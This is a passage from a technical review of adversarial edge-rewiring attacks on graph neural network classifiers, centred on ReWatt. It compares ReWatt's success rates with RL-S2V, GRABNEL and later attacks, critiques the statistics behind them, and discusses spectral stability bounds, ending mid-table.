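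Every target has the same budget, however many edges it has. If a paper has three authors, three rewirings can replace them all. The graph may then contain good evidence that the paper belongs to a different research area. Without a reference classifier like the one Gosch and colleagues used, the success rate cannot distinguish these cases from real mistakes by the victim model.

### Access, queries and scale

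| Attack | Answers from the classifier | Queries per new target | Other requirements | Task | Graph size in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReWatt | Label | About one per rewiring | Practice graphs | Whole graphs | Up to 509 nodes on average |
| RL-S2V | Label | None necessary after training | Practice graphs or nodes | Whole graphs and nodes | Up to 2.4 million nodes |
| GRABNEL | Probabilities | Up to 40 per allowed flip | None | Whole graphs | About 2,000 nodes in a timing test |
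| Blackknife | None | None | True labels and visible edges of many targets | Nodes in heterogeneous graphs | Up to 26,198 nodes |

Whether ReWatt or GRABNEL needs fewer queries depends on how many graphs the attacker wants to change. On REDDIT-MULTI-5K, one pass of ReWatt's training can use as many queries as GRABNEL is allowed for about ten threads. If training takes many passes, ReWatt saves queries only when the attacker plans to attack hundreds or thousands of threads. For attacking a single thread, GRABNEL would do better, provided that the attacker can see the classifier's probabilities.

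The difficulty of the search depends more on how many edges the attacker has to consider than on the number of nodes. The largest graph used to test RL-S2V represents a day of transactions at an online shop and has 8.1 million edges, but the attacker only had to choose one edge to delete within two hops of a target. Blackknife likewise limits the search to edges at the target. An attack on a whole-graph classifier, by contrast, has to search the entire graph.

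Wan and colleagues report that a GRABNEL attack usually takes less than a minute on a graph from IMDB-MULTI and about an hour on one from COLLAB. In a timing test on a graph with 1,961 nodes, each round of the search took about three seconds, nearly all of it for extracting features, fitting the model and converting lists of flips into graphs.

### Newer searches over edges

In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) question the use of gradients for choosing edges. Their attack flips edges to fool node classifiers. They show that a gradient can predict that a flip will lower the loss when it actually raises it, because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in an edge's weight, while a flip adds or removes the whole edge. Two flips that each lower the loss can also raise it when combined. Blackknife's use of fractional edges could lead to the same errors, especially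 since every rewiring combines two flips.

EvA uses the genetic algorithm that Dai and colleagues had used as a baseline. Each candidate is a list of edge flips. The attacker scores each candidate by the classifier's accuracy on the target nodes, combines parts of the best lists, and randomly replaces some flips with others. New flips must touch a target that the classifier still gets right, so the attack does not waste its budget on nodes that are already misclassified. On average, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack.

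Accuracy is a useful score here because it is measured over many nodes and can fall gradually. A single thread's label either changes or doesn't, so an attacker who sees only that label could not rank the candidates that fail to change it. A version of EvA for ReWatt's task would need class probabilities, as GRABNEL does.

Pal, Bachina and colleagues (2025), in *LoReTTA*, choose edges without learning. Their attack poisons the training data of models that predict future links in temporal graphs, where every edge has a time stamp. It ranks edges or moments in time by a simple measure of importance, such as node degree or PageRank, removes the edges that rank highest, and then adds a new edge for each one removed.

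The new edges must join nodes that have never interacted, were active around the chosen time, and have lost edges that need replacing. Pal and colleagues do not require the new edge to share an end with the old one, as ReWatt does, and they set no two-hop limit. The attacker needs the training data but not queries or a substitute model.

The attack reduced performance by 29.5% on average across four datasets and four models, but it used a perturbation rate of 0.3, ten times the highest ratio that Ma and colleagues tested. The exact number of changes is unclear. Pal and colleagues state that removals and additions together stay within 30% of the edges, but their procedure removes 30% of the edges and then replaces each one, which would make twice as many changes as the stated limit.

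## How often do rewiring attacks succeed, and what does the two-hop limit cost?

With a budget of 3% of the edges, ReWatt changed the predicted label of 36.5% of the test threads from REDDIT-MULTI-12K, 27.0% of those from REDDIT-MULTI-5K and 22.6% of the film casts in IMDB-MULTI. Ma and colleagues measured these rates against a three-layer GCN, on graphs they had not used to train the classifier or the attacker.

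The table compares the success rates of ReWatt, random rewiring, and two variants of ReWatt, one without the two-hop limit and one with a fixed penalty of 0.5 per failed step. In the last column, random rewiring gets only as many steps as ReWatt used on the same graph.

| Collection | p | ReWatt | No two-hop limit | Fixed penalty | Random, full budget | Random, ReWatt's number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
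| REDDIT-MULTI-12K | 1% | 24.8% | 26.1% | 17.6% | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| REDDIT-MULTI-12K | 2% | 33.3% | 35.1% | 25.7% | 15.7% | 6.7% |
| REDDIT-MULTI-12K | 3% | 36.5% | 42.8% | 31.1% | 21.6% | 9.45% |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 1% | 11.2% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 2% | 20.2% | 21.3% | 14.6% | 12.4% | 6.74% |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 3% | 27.0% | 30.3% | 19.1% | 16.9% | 11.0% |
| IMDB-MULTI | 1% | 22.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% | 1.33% | 1.0% |
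| IMDB-MULTI | 2% | 22.3% | 23.0% | 21.3% | 1.33% | 1.33% |
| IMDB-MULTI | 3% | 22.6% | 23.6% | 21.6% | 1.66% | 1.66% |

Random rewiring does surprisingly well on the Reddit threads, changing about one predicted label in five or six at p = 3%, so many of these predictions were unstable even under random changes. ReWatt's training raises the success rate to about 1.7 times the random rate on REDDIT-MULTI-12K and 1.6 times on REDDIT-MULTI-5K. On IMDB-MULTI, random rewiring almost never works, and ReWatt succeeds about 14 times as often.

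The last column of the table understates how well random rewiring works. This baseline gets only as many rewirings as ReWatt used on each graph, and ReWatt stops as soon as the label changes, so the baseline gets the fewest rewirings on the graphs that were easiest for ReWatt to attack. Random rewiring with the full budget is the fairer comparison.

The fixed penalty lowers ReWatt's success rate most on the Reddit collections, where budgets vary widely between threads. On REDDIT-MULTI-5K at p = 3%, the fixed-penalty version succeeds on 19.1% of threads, barely more than random rewiring. On IMDB-MULTI, the fixed penalty lowers the success rate by only about one percentage point. The average graph there has a budget of one or two rewirings, so scaling the penalty to the budget makes little difference.

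### ReWatt against RL-S2V

Ma and colleagues compared the success rates of ReWatt and RL-S2V at fixed budgets of K rewirings, or 2K flips, per graph.

| Collection | K | ReWatt | RL-S2V |
|---|---|---|---|
| REDDIT-MULTI-12K | 1 | 14.4% | 9.46% |
| REDDIT-MULTI-12K | 2 | 21.6% | 18.5% |
| REDDIT-MULTI-12K | 3 | 23.4% | 21.1% |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 1 | 8.99% | 4.49% |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 2 | 16.9% | 16.9% |
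| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 3 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| IMDB-MULTI | 1 | 22.3% | 2.00% |
| IMDB-MULTI | 2 | 22.3% | 6.00% |
| IMDB-MULTI | 3 | 22.6% | 3.33% |

ReWatt is ahead in seven of the nine comparisons and ties with the other attack on REDDIT-MULTI-5K at K = 2 and K = 3. On REDDIT-MULTI-12K, ReWatt's lead shrinks from about five percentage points to about two as the budget grows.

The experiment compares two ways of searching for attacks, so ReWatt's leads do not show that rewirings do more damage than free flips. RL-S2V can delete the edge f–s and then add f–t, so every attack available to ReWatt was also available to RL-S2V. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the best attack available to RL-S2V must therefore be at least as good as the best available to ReWatt, but note that neither method is sure to find its best attack.

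RL-S2V seems to have searched badly on IMDB-MULTI. Its success rate fell from 6.00% to 3.33% when the budget rose from four flips to six, although a larger budget should never hurt, since an attacker can use up spare flips by adding an edge and deleting it again. Its rates there are also not far above those of random rewiring. ReWatt's largest lead may therefore be mostly due to how little RL-S2V learned.

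### How many graphs do the percentages stand for?

Ma and colleagues report only percentages, but the number of test graphs can be inferred from them. The IMDB-MULTI figures fit 300 graphs, exactly the 20% they set aside. The Reddit figures fit 222 and 89 threads (8.99%, for example, is 8 out of 89), slightly under 2% of each collection. If this inference is right, ReWatt at p = 3% succeeded on 81 of 222 threads, 24 of 89 threads and 68 of 300 film casts.

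Because the samples are so small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 30–43% for REDDIT-MULTI-12K, 19–37% for REDDIT-MULTI-5K and 18–28% for IMDB-MULTI. ReWatt's lead over RL-S2V is only five threads on REDDIT-MULTI-12K at K = 3 and four on REDDIT-MULTI-5K at K = 1.

These intervals account only for the variation from which graphs were in the test set. A learned attack's results can also vary between training runs, and Ma and colleagues do not report repeated runs. The two versions of their paper give some idea of how much the results can change. For ReWatt on REDDIT-MULTI-12K at p = 3%, the preprint gave a success rate of 38.7%, which is five more graphs than in the later version. For ReWatt without the two-hop limit on IMDB-MULTI at p = 1%, it gave 24.3%, which is seven more graphs. The figures for RL-S2V and random rewiring are identical in both versions, and Ma and colleagues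 do not explain in either why the others changed.

A gap of seven graphs or fewer is therefore weak evidence that one attack is better than another. At p = 3%, ReWatt's lead over random rewiring is well above that on REDDIT-MULTI-12K (33 graphs) and IMDB-MULTI (63 graphs). Its lead of nine graphs on REDDIT-MULTI-5K is suggestive but not conclusive.

### A changed label is not always a new mistake

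ReWatt's success rate includes graphs that the classifier had already labelled wrongly, and there may be many of them. Ma and colleagues do not report their classifier's accuracy, but a similar three-layer GCN with max pooling, which Wan and colleagues trained on REDDIT-MULTI-5K, labelled only 45.2% of the test threads correctly.

If Ma and colleagues' classifier did equally well, about 40 of the 89 threads started with the right label. ReWatt changed 24 labels, a success rate of 27.0%. Accuracy would have fallen to 18% if all 24 were right at first, or risen to 72% if all 24 were wrong and became right. The success rate is compatible with both extremes, though neither is likely.

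Altering a graph can improve accuracy in practice too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested GNNs on MUTAG, a collection of 188 molecules in two classes, in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*. Random edge flips equal in number to 5% of each test graph's edges raised a GCN's accuracy from 70.0% to 73.2%, averaged over ten trained models. Every changed prediction in that test would count as a successful attack under Ma and colleagues' definition.

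### What does ReWatt gain without the two-hop limit?

Ma and colleagues conclude that ReWatt performs better without the two-hop limit. To show how firm that conclusion is, each cell gives the inferred number of successes at p = 1%, 2% and 3%.

| Version | REDDIT-MULTI-12K (222) | REDDIT-MULTI-5K (89) | IMDB-MULTI (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the two-hop limit | 55, 74, 81 | 10, 18, 24 | 67, 67, 68 |
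| Without the limit | 58, 78, 95 | 5, 19, 27 | 66, 69, 71 |

Removing the limit helps the attacker in seven of the nine comparisons, but in six of those the gain is four graphs or fewer. The exception is REDDIT-MULTI-12K at p = 3%, where the attack succeeds on 14 more threads, or 6.3 percentage points, without the limit. The preprint's figure for standard ReWatt would reduce this gap to nine threads.

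IMDB-MULTI gives a rough measure of the noise, because the two-hop limit rules out no first rewirings there and most of its graphs get only one rewiring at p = 1%. At that budget, the two versions still differ by one graph in the later paper and by four in the preprint, which is about as large as most of the gains in the table.

On REDDIT-MULTI-5K at p = 1%, the unrestricted version succeeds on five threads and standard ReWatt on ten. Ma and colleagues do not report which threads these were. The evidence for the two-hop limit would be strongest if standard ReWatt succeeded on the same five threads and five more. Even then, the difference could easily be luck, because two equally good attacks that disagreed on five threads would split them five to none about once in 16 times.

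### How can more choice make a learned attack worse?

ReWatt's attacker has to learn from a limited number of trials which rewirings are worth using, and having more options makes that harder. An attacker that tested every possible sequence of rewirings would never do worse with more options, because it could ignore the extra ones.

An average REDDIT-MULTI-5K thread has 509 users, and the unrestricted version can attach node f to about 505 of them. The standard version can have far fewer choices, especially in a thread without a large hub. The attacker trains on about 400 threads and receives the same penalty for every failed rewiring, so it learns little about which of the 505 candidates came close to working.

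The node vectors may add to the difficulty. According to the preprint, the attacker's own GCN has two layers, so each node's vector describes only its surroundings within two hops. If t is two hops from f, their vectors describe overlapping surroundings, but if t is far away, its vector describes an unrelated part of the thread and does not show where that part lies relative to f.

A poorly focused policy should hurt an attack most when the budget is small. At p = 1% the average REDDIT-MULTI-5K thread allows about six rewirings, so wasting a few can decide the outcome, while at p = 3% the attacker has enough rewirings to recover. The results fit this pattern: the unrestricted version succeeds less often than the two-hop version at 1% and slightly more often at 2% and 3%. But the counts are too small to rule out chance.

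GRABNEL provides cleaner evidence that a larger search can give worse results. Its standard attack chooses one flip at a time. Wan and colleagues also tried choosing all the flips together, which can reach every graph the standard attack can, but this version had a lower success rate on both collections they tested. They attribute this to the number of combinations, which grows exponentially with the budget and becomes too large to explore with the statistical model, even on modestly sized graphs.

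### Free flips, short flips and rewirings on proteins

Ma and colleagues' experiment changes only the hop limit and always uses rewirings. Wan and colleagues separated the two restrictions by running GRABNEL in three ways against a GCN trained on the PROTEINS collection:

- The attacker may flip any pair of nodes.
- The attacker may delete any edge, but may add one only between nodes at most two hops apart.
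- The attacker may only make rewirings, and the new edge must again join nodes at most two hops apart.

The hop limit alone did not reduce the success rate. Wan and colleagues explain that even when unrestricted, GRABNEL tends to make changes close together in the graph, so most of its new edges may already satisfy the limit. Requiring rewirings reduced the success rate slightly.

The second result also makes sense, because an attacker limited to rewirings cannot add two edges without also deleting an edge at the same node for each addition. In this experiment, then, the attack is less effective because additions are paired with deletions, not because of the two-hop limit.

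However, the budget was loose enough that it could have hidden a real disadvantage of the two-hop limit. Under the 3% of n² rule used here, even random search makes the GCN misclassify most of these proteins, so forbidding some edge changes should make little difference. Wan and colleagues tested tighter budgets on this collection only with unrestricted edge flips.

The two experiments are therefore compatible. The limit seems to lower the success rate only slightly when the attacker can make many changes and see the classifier's probabilities. With ReWatt's small budgets and label-only access, it may lower the rate by a few percentage points on large threads, though the evidence for that comes mainly from one comparison.

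### Almost certain success on images of digits

Rewiring can also defeat an accurate classifier. Wan and colleagues attacked a GNN that recognises handwritten digits with about 95% accuracy. Each image becomes a graph of about 75 patches, and each edge's weight depends on the distance between its two patches. The attacker picks a node u and swaps the weights of edges u–v and u–s. If one weight is zero, the swap is a rewiring without a hop limit.

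GRABNEL eventually fooled the classifier on every graph it attacked, even though the classifier was highly accurate on unaltered graphs. It needed an average of 1.84 swaps per success. A version that chose its swaps by random trial also succeeded on every graph, but needed an average of 2.54.

Such an attack would be hard to carry out on a real image. The edge weights come from the positions of the patches, and swapping two weights usually produces distances that no arrangement of patches could have. A defender could prevent the attack entirely by computing the graph directly from the image.

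### Later attacks on whole graphs

Most later attacks on graph classifiers use free flips, and papers usually report the drop in accuracy instead of the share of changed labels. The table includes results for the graph isomorphism network (GIN), a GNN that adds up the vectors of each node's neighbours without scaling them by degree. Prob-PGD is the attack by Zhang and colleagues.

| Attack and collection | Classifier | Flips allowed | Accuracy before | After the attack | After random flips |
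|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRABNEL, REDDIT-MULTI-5K | GCN | 3% of the edges | 45.2% | 23.7% | 32.8% |
| GRABNEL, REDDIT-MULTI-5K | GIN | 3% of the edges | 48.4% | 29.3% | 42.8% |
| GRABNEL, IMDB-MULTI | GCN | 3% of n² | 50.5% | 45.2% | 47.4% |
| Prob-PGD, MUTAG | GCN | 5% of the edges | 70.0% | 42.9% | 73.2% |
| Prob-PGD, MUTAG | GIN | 5% of the edges | 82.9% | 76.6% | 70.5% |
| Prob-PGD, ENZYMES | GCN | 5% of the edges | 56.3% | 44.3% | 49.6% |

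The first row is the closest later test to ReWatt's, with one of the same collections, the same type of classifier and a budget tied to the number of edges. Wan and colleagues attack only threads that the classifier labels correctly, so the drop in accuracy from 45.2% to 23.7% means that GRABNEL fooled the classifier on 47.5% of those threads. ReWatt's success rate was 27.0%, with a budget that allowed twice as many flips. But GRABNEL also uses the classifier's output probabilities, makes many more queries per thread and can flip any pair of users, so the difference does not show how much the restriction to rewiring lowers the success rate.

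On IMDB-MULTI the order reverses. GRABNEL changed the labels of only 10.5% of the correctly labelled film casts with about five flips in an average graph, while ReWatt changed 22.3% of all labels with a budget of one rewiring. GRABNEL had more information, more changes and fewer restrictions, so it should not have done worse against the same classifier. Perhaps Ma and colleagues' classifier was more fragile, or many of ReWatt's successes were graphs that were already mislabelled. A simple attack with access to the model's gradients changed the labels of 22.2% of the correctly labelled casts in the same test as GRABNEL, so GRABNEL also missed some possible attacks.

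Prob-PGD needs no labels. It looks for the flips that should change the node vectors most, given how the GNN combines neighbours and how the node features vary together. Its 5% budget allows more flips than ReWatt may make at p = 2%, but fewer than at p = 3%. The attack was effective against the GCN on MUTAG, but it damaged the GIN less than random flips did. Zhang and colleagues tested on 20% of each collection, which is only about 38 molecules for MUTAG. Free flips can also produce molecules that could not exist.

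*A Novel Unsupervised Structural Attack and Defense for Graph Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ReWatt as a baseline for a new attack that uses neither labels nor any output from the classifier. The tests covered three-layer classifiers on six collections of molecules, proteins, citations and scientific collaborations. With three edge changes per graph, the new attack lowered a GCN's accuracy by at most 6.67 percentage points. The largest drop was 11.67 points, for a graph attention network, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Wang and colleagues describe ReWatt as similarly effective.

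Three changes are a very small budget for some of these graphs, about 0.1% of the edges in an average COLLAB graph. *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (2025) tests a defence for graph classifiers against attacks with a much larger budget, 20% of the edges. For an average REDDIT-MULTI-5K thread, that would be about 119 flips, compared with 36 for ReWatt at p = 3%.

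All these rates are lower limits on how vulnerable the classifiers are, because a search can fail even when a successful attack exists. An exact verifier can determine whether one exists within a given budget. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* reports that a small budget was enough to change the prediction in most of the cases it examined. In one MUTAG example, adding or deleting a single edge was enough, although the altered molecules were invalid. The 73% of REDDIT-MULTI-5K threads on which ReWatt failed at p = 3% may therefore include many on which a better search would have succeeded with the same budget.

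None of these later tests repeats ReWatt's setting. Wan and colleagues use one of its Reddit collections but test free edge flips there, and Wang and colleagues run ReWatt on other collections. Gao and colleagues' Blackknife attacks by rewiring, but it targets single nodes. A proper replication would train ReWatt several times, both with and without the two-hop limit, and count only the threads the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

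## Why can a few moved edges change the prediction?

A GCN layer's edge weights, 1/√(d_u·d_v), are the non-zero entries of the normalised adjacency matrix, D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2). A rewiring (f, s, t) sets the entry for f and s to zero and makes the entry for f and t non-zero. Because s loses an edge and t gains one, the edges that s keeps generally get heavier and the edges that t already had get lighter.

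If Eli moves the reply from Dev to Ana, that one moved edge changes every weight in the thread. The weight between Dev and Eli drops from 0.71 to 0, and the new edge between Ana and Eli gets a weight of 0.50. The weights on Ana's edges to Ben and Carla fall from 0.58 to 0.50, and the weight on Ana's edge to Dev rises from 0.41 to 0.50.

The table follows the values through the layers, again with a single feature of 1 for everybody and W = 1 in each layer.

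| | One layer, before | One layer, after | Three layers, before | Three layers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.56 | 2.00 | 1.51 | 2.00 |
| Ben | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Carla | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Dev | 1.12 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 0.50 |
| Eli | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Largest value | 1.56 | 2.00 | 1.51 | 2.00 |
| Sum | 4.54 | 4.00 | 4.62 | 4.00 |

### How far the change travels

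After one layer, a rewiring can affect s, t and all their neighbours, including f. Each additional layer spreads the effect by one hop, so after three layers it can reach every node within three hops of s in the old graph or of t in the new one. The effect of a double edge swap spreads one hop less because the swap does not change the weights of the other edges.

How many users a rewiring can affect depends on the thread's shape. In a chain of 391 users, where each replied to the one before, moving one end of an edge to the next user can affect at most eight users in a three-layer GCN. If 390 users all reply to one poster instead, everyone is within two hops of everyone else, and any rewiring can affect all 391.

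Pooling then affects how much of this reaches the classifier's last step. In Ana's thread, max pooling raises the three-layer result from 1.51 to 2.00, while summing lowers it from 4.62 to 4.00. Max pooling can also leave the pooled vector unchanged, if the largest value in each coordinate belongs to a node that the rewiring does not affect and no other node's value exceeds it.

A different pooled vector changes the predicted label only if another label's score exceeds the original label's. If the two most likely labels have probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, almost any shift toward the second label changes the prediction. Such near-ties may explain why random rewiring alone changed so many labels on the Reddit threads.

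### A bound for double edge swaps

Kenlay and colleagues limit how much a set of double edge swaps can change the normalised adjacency matrix. If E is the new matrix minus the old one, then

‖E‖₂ ≤ the largest value, over all nodes u, of 2R_u / √((d_u + γ)(δ_u + γ))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ‖E‖₂ is the size of the largest change that E can cause in one multiplication, when each node has one number and the squares of these numbers add up to 1.
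- R_u is the number of swaps that involve node u.
- d_u is the degree of u, which swaps do not change.
- δ_u is the smallest degree among the nodes that u loses or gains as neighbours.
- γ is the weight of the self-loop added to every node. It is 1 in the usual GCN and 0 in the formula that Ma and colleagues use.

The proof uses the fact that ‖E‖₂ is at most the largest sum of absolute values in any row of E. Each swap removes one entry from the row of u and adds another, and neither can exceed 1/√((d_u + γ)(δ_u + γ)). R_u swaps therefore contribute 2R_u such entries.

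For one swap with γ = 1, the bound is 2/√(3·3) = 0.67 if all nodes have degree 2, and 2/√(100·100) = 0.02 if all have degree 99. For comparison, no two such matrices can differ by more than 2. A swap among well-connected nodes can therefore have only a small effect in one layer. The bound also grows with R_u, so it is smaller when the changes are spread across the graph than when they are concentrated at one node.

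When all four nodes have the same degree, one swap can reach the bound. This happens if u and v have the value 1/2 while u′ and v′ have −1/2, so that each node loses a neighbour with the same value and gains one with the opposite value. If all four have the same value, the swap does not change the layer's output. The bound covers the worst possible features, and the change may be much smaller with real ones.

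Kenlay and colleagues extend the bound to a whole GCN by multiplying it by the number of layers, the square root of the number of features and the norms of the weight matrices. With three layers, one feature and weight norms of 1, the bound for the degree-2 example becomes 2.0. This is uninformative because the outputs have length at most 1, so they cannot differ by more than 2 anyway. For degree 99 the bound is 0.06, which is still informative. The average user in REDDIT-MULTI-5K has 2.3 edges, which is close to the uninformative degree-2 example.

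### Rewirings that change degrees

The 2020 bound does not cover a ReWatt rewiring, because its proof relies on all degrees staying fixed, and s and t change degree.

*Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters* (Kenlay, Thanou and Dong, 2021) adds a term for edges that stay in place but change weight. The new bound allows any mix of additions and deletions, as long as no node is isolated and no node's degree doubles or more. The rewiring (1, 2, 4) in the graph of two triangles meets both conditions. Without self-loops, the bound for this rewiring is 1.41, while the matrix changes by 0.64.

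Many rewirings in discussion threads don't meet the bound's conditions, because the node losing an edge, s, has no other edges and becomes isolated, or the node gaining one, t, had only one edge and its degree doubles. In the thread where 390 people reply only to one poster, every valid rewiring moves a reply to someone with a single edge, so the bound applies to none of them.

### Do attackers prefer hubs or quiet users?

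Both bounds suggest that an attacker should change edges between low-degree nodes and keep the changes close together. Kenlay and colleagues tested this in 2021 on random graphs of 100 nodes. They used a fixed filter instead of a trained classifier and allowed edits equal to 10% of the number of edges. A gradient-based attack changed the filter's output more than random edits did. It tended to target low-degree nodes in graphs with hubs, and to add edges next to each other in graphs where every node had three edges.

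Wan and colleagues saw similar patterns in GRABNEL's successful attacks on graph classifiers, where the changed edges often shared a node or lay close together. Many of the attacks also altered community structure, in ways that depended on the model. On graphs of film casts, attacks on a GCN tended to merge communities or delete edges inside them, while attacks on a GIN tended to add edges inside communities and delete edges between them.

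The preference for low-degree nodes was clearest in an attack on a fake-news detector for Twitter. The accounts that GRABNEL added attached to accounts on the periphery of the discussion, and almost never directly to the original tweet's author. These are qualitative observations from example graphs, and the search itself may have caused some of the clustering, because GRABNEL's new candidate flips share a node with promising earlier ones.

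ReWatt appears to do the opposite, since every rewiring in the two sample threads from Ma and colleagues involves the node with the highest degree. But this could happen without any preference for hubs, because if everyone replies to one poster, every possible rewiring involves that poster. RL-S2V provides stronger evidence of such a preference. Ma and colleagues saw it follow a similar strategy, even though it can choose any pair of users and only about 0.5% of the pairs in such a thread include the poster.

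The two patterns are compatible, because a single rewiring can involve a hub and two quiet users. Take the thread with 390 repliers and move one reply from the poster to another replier. With a feature of 1 for everyone and no self-loops, one layer gives these values:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Poster | 19.75 | 19.71 |
| Replier who moves (f) | 0.051 | 0.707 |
| Replier who gains an edge (t) | 0.051 | 0.743 |
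| Each of the other 388 repliers | 0.0506 | 0.0507 |
| Sum over all users | 39.5 | 40.8 |

Almost all of the change in the sum comes from the two repliers, even though the rewiring also involves the poster at the hub. The poster's value falls by only 0.2%, and each of the other repliers' values barely changes. With max pooling, the result would fall by 0.2%, because the poster has the largest value. A trained GCN has many coordinates, though, and some may have their largest values at ordinary users.

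Hubs can still matter in attacks on graph classifiers. As Wan and colleagues point out, a change at a high-degree node is likely to spread to more of the graph, and a graph classifier pools all the nodes. Neither bound includes this pooling. The spread does not help in the same way when the attack targets a single node's prediction. An attacker of a graph classifier therefore has to weigh a large effect on a few nodes against a small effect on many.

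Attacks on features favour hubs. For a GCN without ReLU, *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* proves that the most damaging feature change at a node of degree d is proportional to √(d + 1). The change to the features of a node with 99 neighbours should be 5.8 times as large as for a node with two. A hub's altered features reach all its neighbours, whereas a moved edge at a hub is only one of many.

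### What makes one edge strong?

An attacker can use node degree to work out how much weight a new edge will have, but the damage also depends on the information the edge carries. In *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025) score a new edge by multiplying its weight in a GCN by the dissimilarity between the class probabilities that a substitute GCN predicts for the two nodes.

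They tested the score on node classifiers, letting the attacker add up to as many edges as the target node already had. On Cora, adding the edges with the highest scores fooled a GCN on 74.7% of targets. A second attack used the score only to shortlist edges, then repeatedly added the one that most reduced the substitute model's confidence in the right class. It succeeded on 93.6% of targets. The score is therefore a useful guide, but the attack succeeds much more often when the attacker also checks each edge's effect on the prediction.

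The two best attacks chose nodes with an average degree between 1.15 and 1.94, depending on the attack and dataset, compared with 3.5 to 4.5 for all nodes. Almost none of the chosen nodes shared the target's class. These results support preferring low-degree nodes, but only when adding edges in graphs where neighbours usually belong to the same class.

A rewiring also deletes an edge, and the two changes interact at f. A result by Zhang and colleagues makes this precise for a simple layer that just adds up each node's neighbours. If each node has one feature x, the squared change in the layer's output, summed over all nodes, is

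(x[s] − x[t])² + 2x[f]²

The first term is the change at f, which receives t's value instead of s's. The second is the change at s, which no longer receives f's value, and at t, which now does. If s and t have the same feature, nothing changes at f in this layer. The two-hop limit may therefore weaken an attack when nearby nodes have similar features, since it rules out many choices for t that differ more from s.

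### Did the failed attacks nearly succeed?

Ma and colleagues also measured how far each attack on REDDIT-MULTI-12K at p = 3% moved the classifier's pooled vector, relative to its original length, and how much it changed the label probabilities. ReWatt changed both more than random rewiring did with the same number of steps, even on threads where ReWatt failed to change the label. Ma and colleagues conclude that the failed attacks were altering the threads in the right way and may only have run out of budget.

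The threads where the attack failed provide the fairer comparison, because ReWatt and the random baseline both used the whole budget on them. They are good evidence that the policy had learned which rewirings the classifier is sensitive to, but weaker evidence that it was close to success. Both measures record the size of a change and ignore its direction, so a rewiring that made the classifier more certain of its original label would also score highly.

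Other experiments confirm that larger changes to the node vectors do not always reduce accuracy more. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a GIN on the MUTAG molecules, their method moved the node vectors more than three times as far as random flips did, yet reduced accuracy less. *PEANUT* (2026), which attacks by adding nodes, explains that in node classifiers, even a large change in a node's vector has no effect on the prediction if the ranking of the classes stays the same.

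The worst-case approach behind the bounds can also select flips that do little damage with the actual features. Zhang and colleagues tested an attack that searches for the flips with the largest worst-case effect over all possible features. Against a GCN on MUTAG, it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and moved the node vectors less than random flips did. Their own attack, which uses the actual features, lowered accuracy by 27 points with the same budget.

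### Can a change be small in the spectrum but large for the model?

Without self-loops, a GCN layer's matrix is I − L, where L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) is the normalised Laplacian. If λ is an eigenvalue of L, the layer multiplies the part of the input along its eigenvector by 1 − λ. In *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance*, Lin, Blaser and Wang (2021) therefore choose edge flips that change these eigenvalues as much as possible. They report that this works against node classifiers in both evasion and poisoning attacks.

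SPAC tries to make large changes to the graph's eigenvalues, whereas Ma and colleagues chose rewiring for ReWatt partly to keep those changes small (they use the ordinary Laplacian, D − A). Both attacks can fool a GCN because a layer's output depends on the eigenvalues, the eigenvectors and how the eigenvectors line up with the node features.

Moving Ben's edge from Ana to Dev leaves every eigenvalue of both Laplacians unchanged, so a monitor that compared eigenvalues would not detect it, but the move can still change the network's output. Suppose the only feature marks who opened the discussion, with 1 for Ana and 0 for everyone else. After one layer and max pooling, the result rises from 0.58 to 0.71 because Ana has fewer neighbours and Carla's edge to Ana becomes heavier.

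Conversely, moving one reply in the thread with 390 repliers cuts the algebraic connectivity by more than half but changes the max-pooled value in the example above by only 0.2%. Keeping eigenvalue changes small may help an attacker avoid a spectral monitor, but it does not limit how much the prediction can change.

Spectral methods can give more information about damage when they include the model's behaviour. *SEA* (Wang, 2025) builds one graph linking nodes with similar inputs and another linking nodes to which the trained model gives similar vectors. Comparing the two graphs' Laplacians shows where the model gives dissimilar vectors to similar inputs, and *SEA* uses this to rank Cora's edges by vulnerability. The attack then doubles the weights of the 10% of edges ranked most vulnerable, without moving any edge.

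Doubling the weights of more than 500 edges chosen by the ranking lowered a GCN's accuracy by 1.23 percentage points, from 89.5%, while doubling the weights of randomly chosen edges raised it by 0.25 points on average. The ranking therefore seems to pick out more sensitive edges than chance does. However, the drop is small for so many changed edges, and an attacker who can only add or delete whole edges could not double their weights.

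## How do rewiring attacks compare with feature attacks and injection attacks?

Rewiring, feature and injection attacks each require control over a different part of the data. An attacker who cannot move edges may still be able to change the features of existing nodes or add new nodes.

| | Rewiring | Feature attack | Injection attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must control | Links between existing nodes | Records of existing nodes | New nodes and their links |
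| What stays the same | The set of nodes and the number of edges | All nodes and edges | Existing nodes, their records and the edges among them |
| What the budget counts | Rewirings | Changed entries or the size of the change, sometimes with a cap on the number of nodes | New nodes and edges per new node |
| Where traces appear | Edit logs and the degrees of s and t | Earlier copies of the records, or a second measurement of the same thing | Sign-up dates and rising counts of nodes and edges |

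Suppose everyone in Ana's thread has a feature value of 1 and the model is a single GCN layer without self-loops. The attacker can move Eli's reply from Dev to Ana, raise Eli's feature value, or open a new account called Fay and use it to reply to Ben.

| Change | Largest value | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 4.54 |
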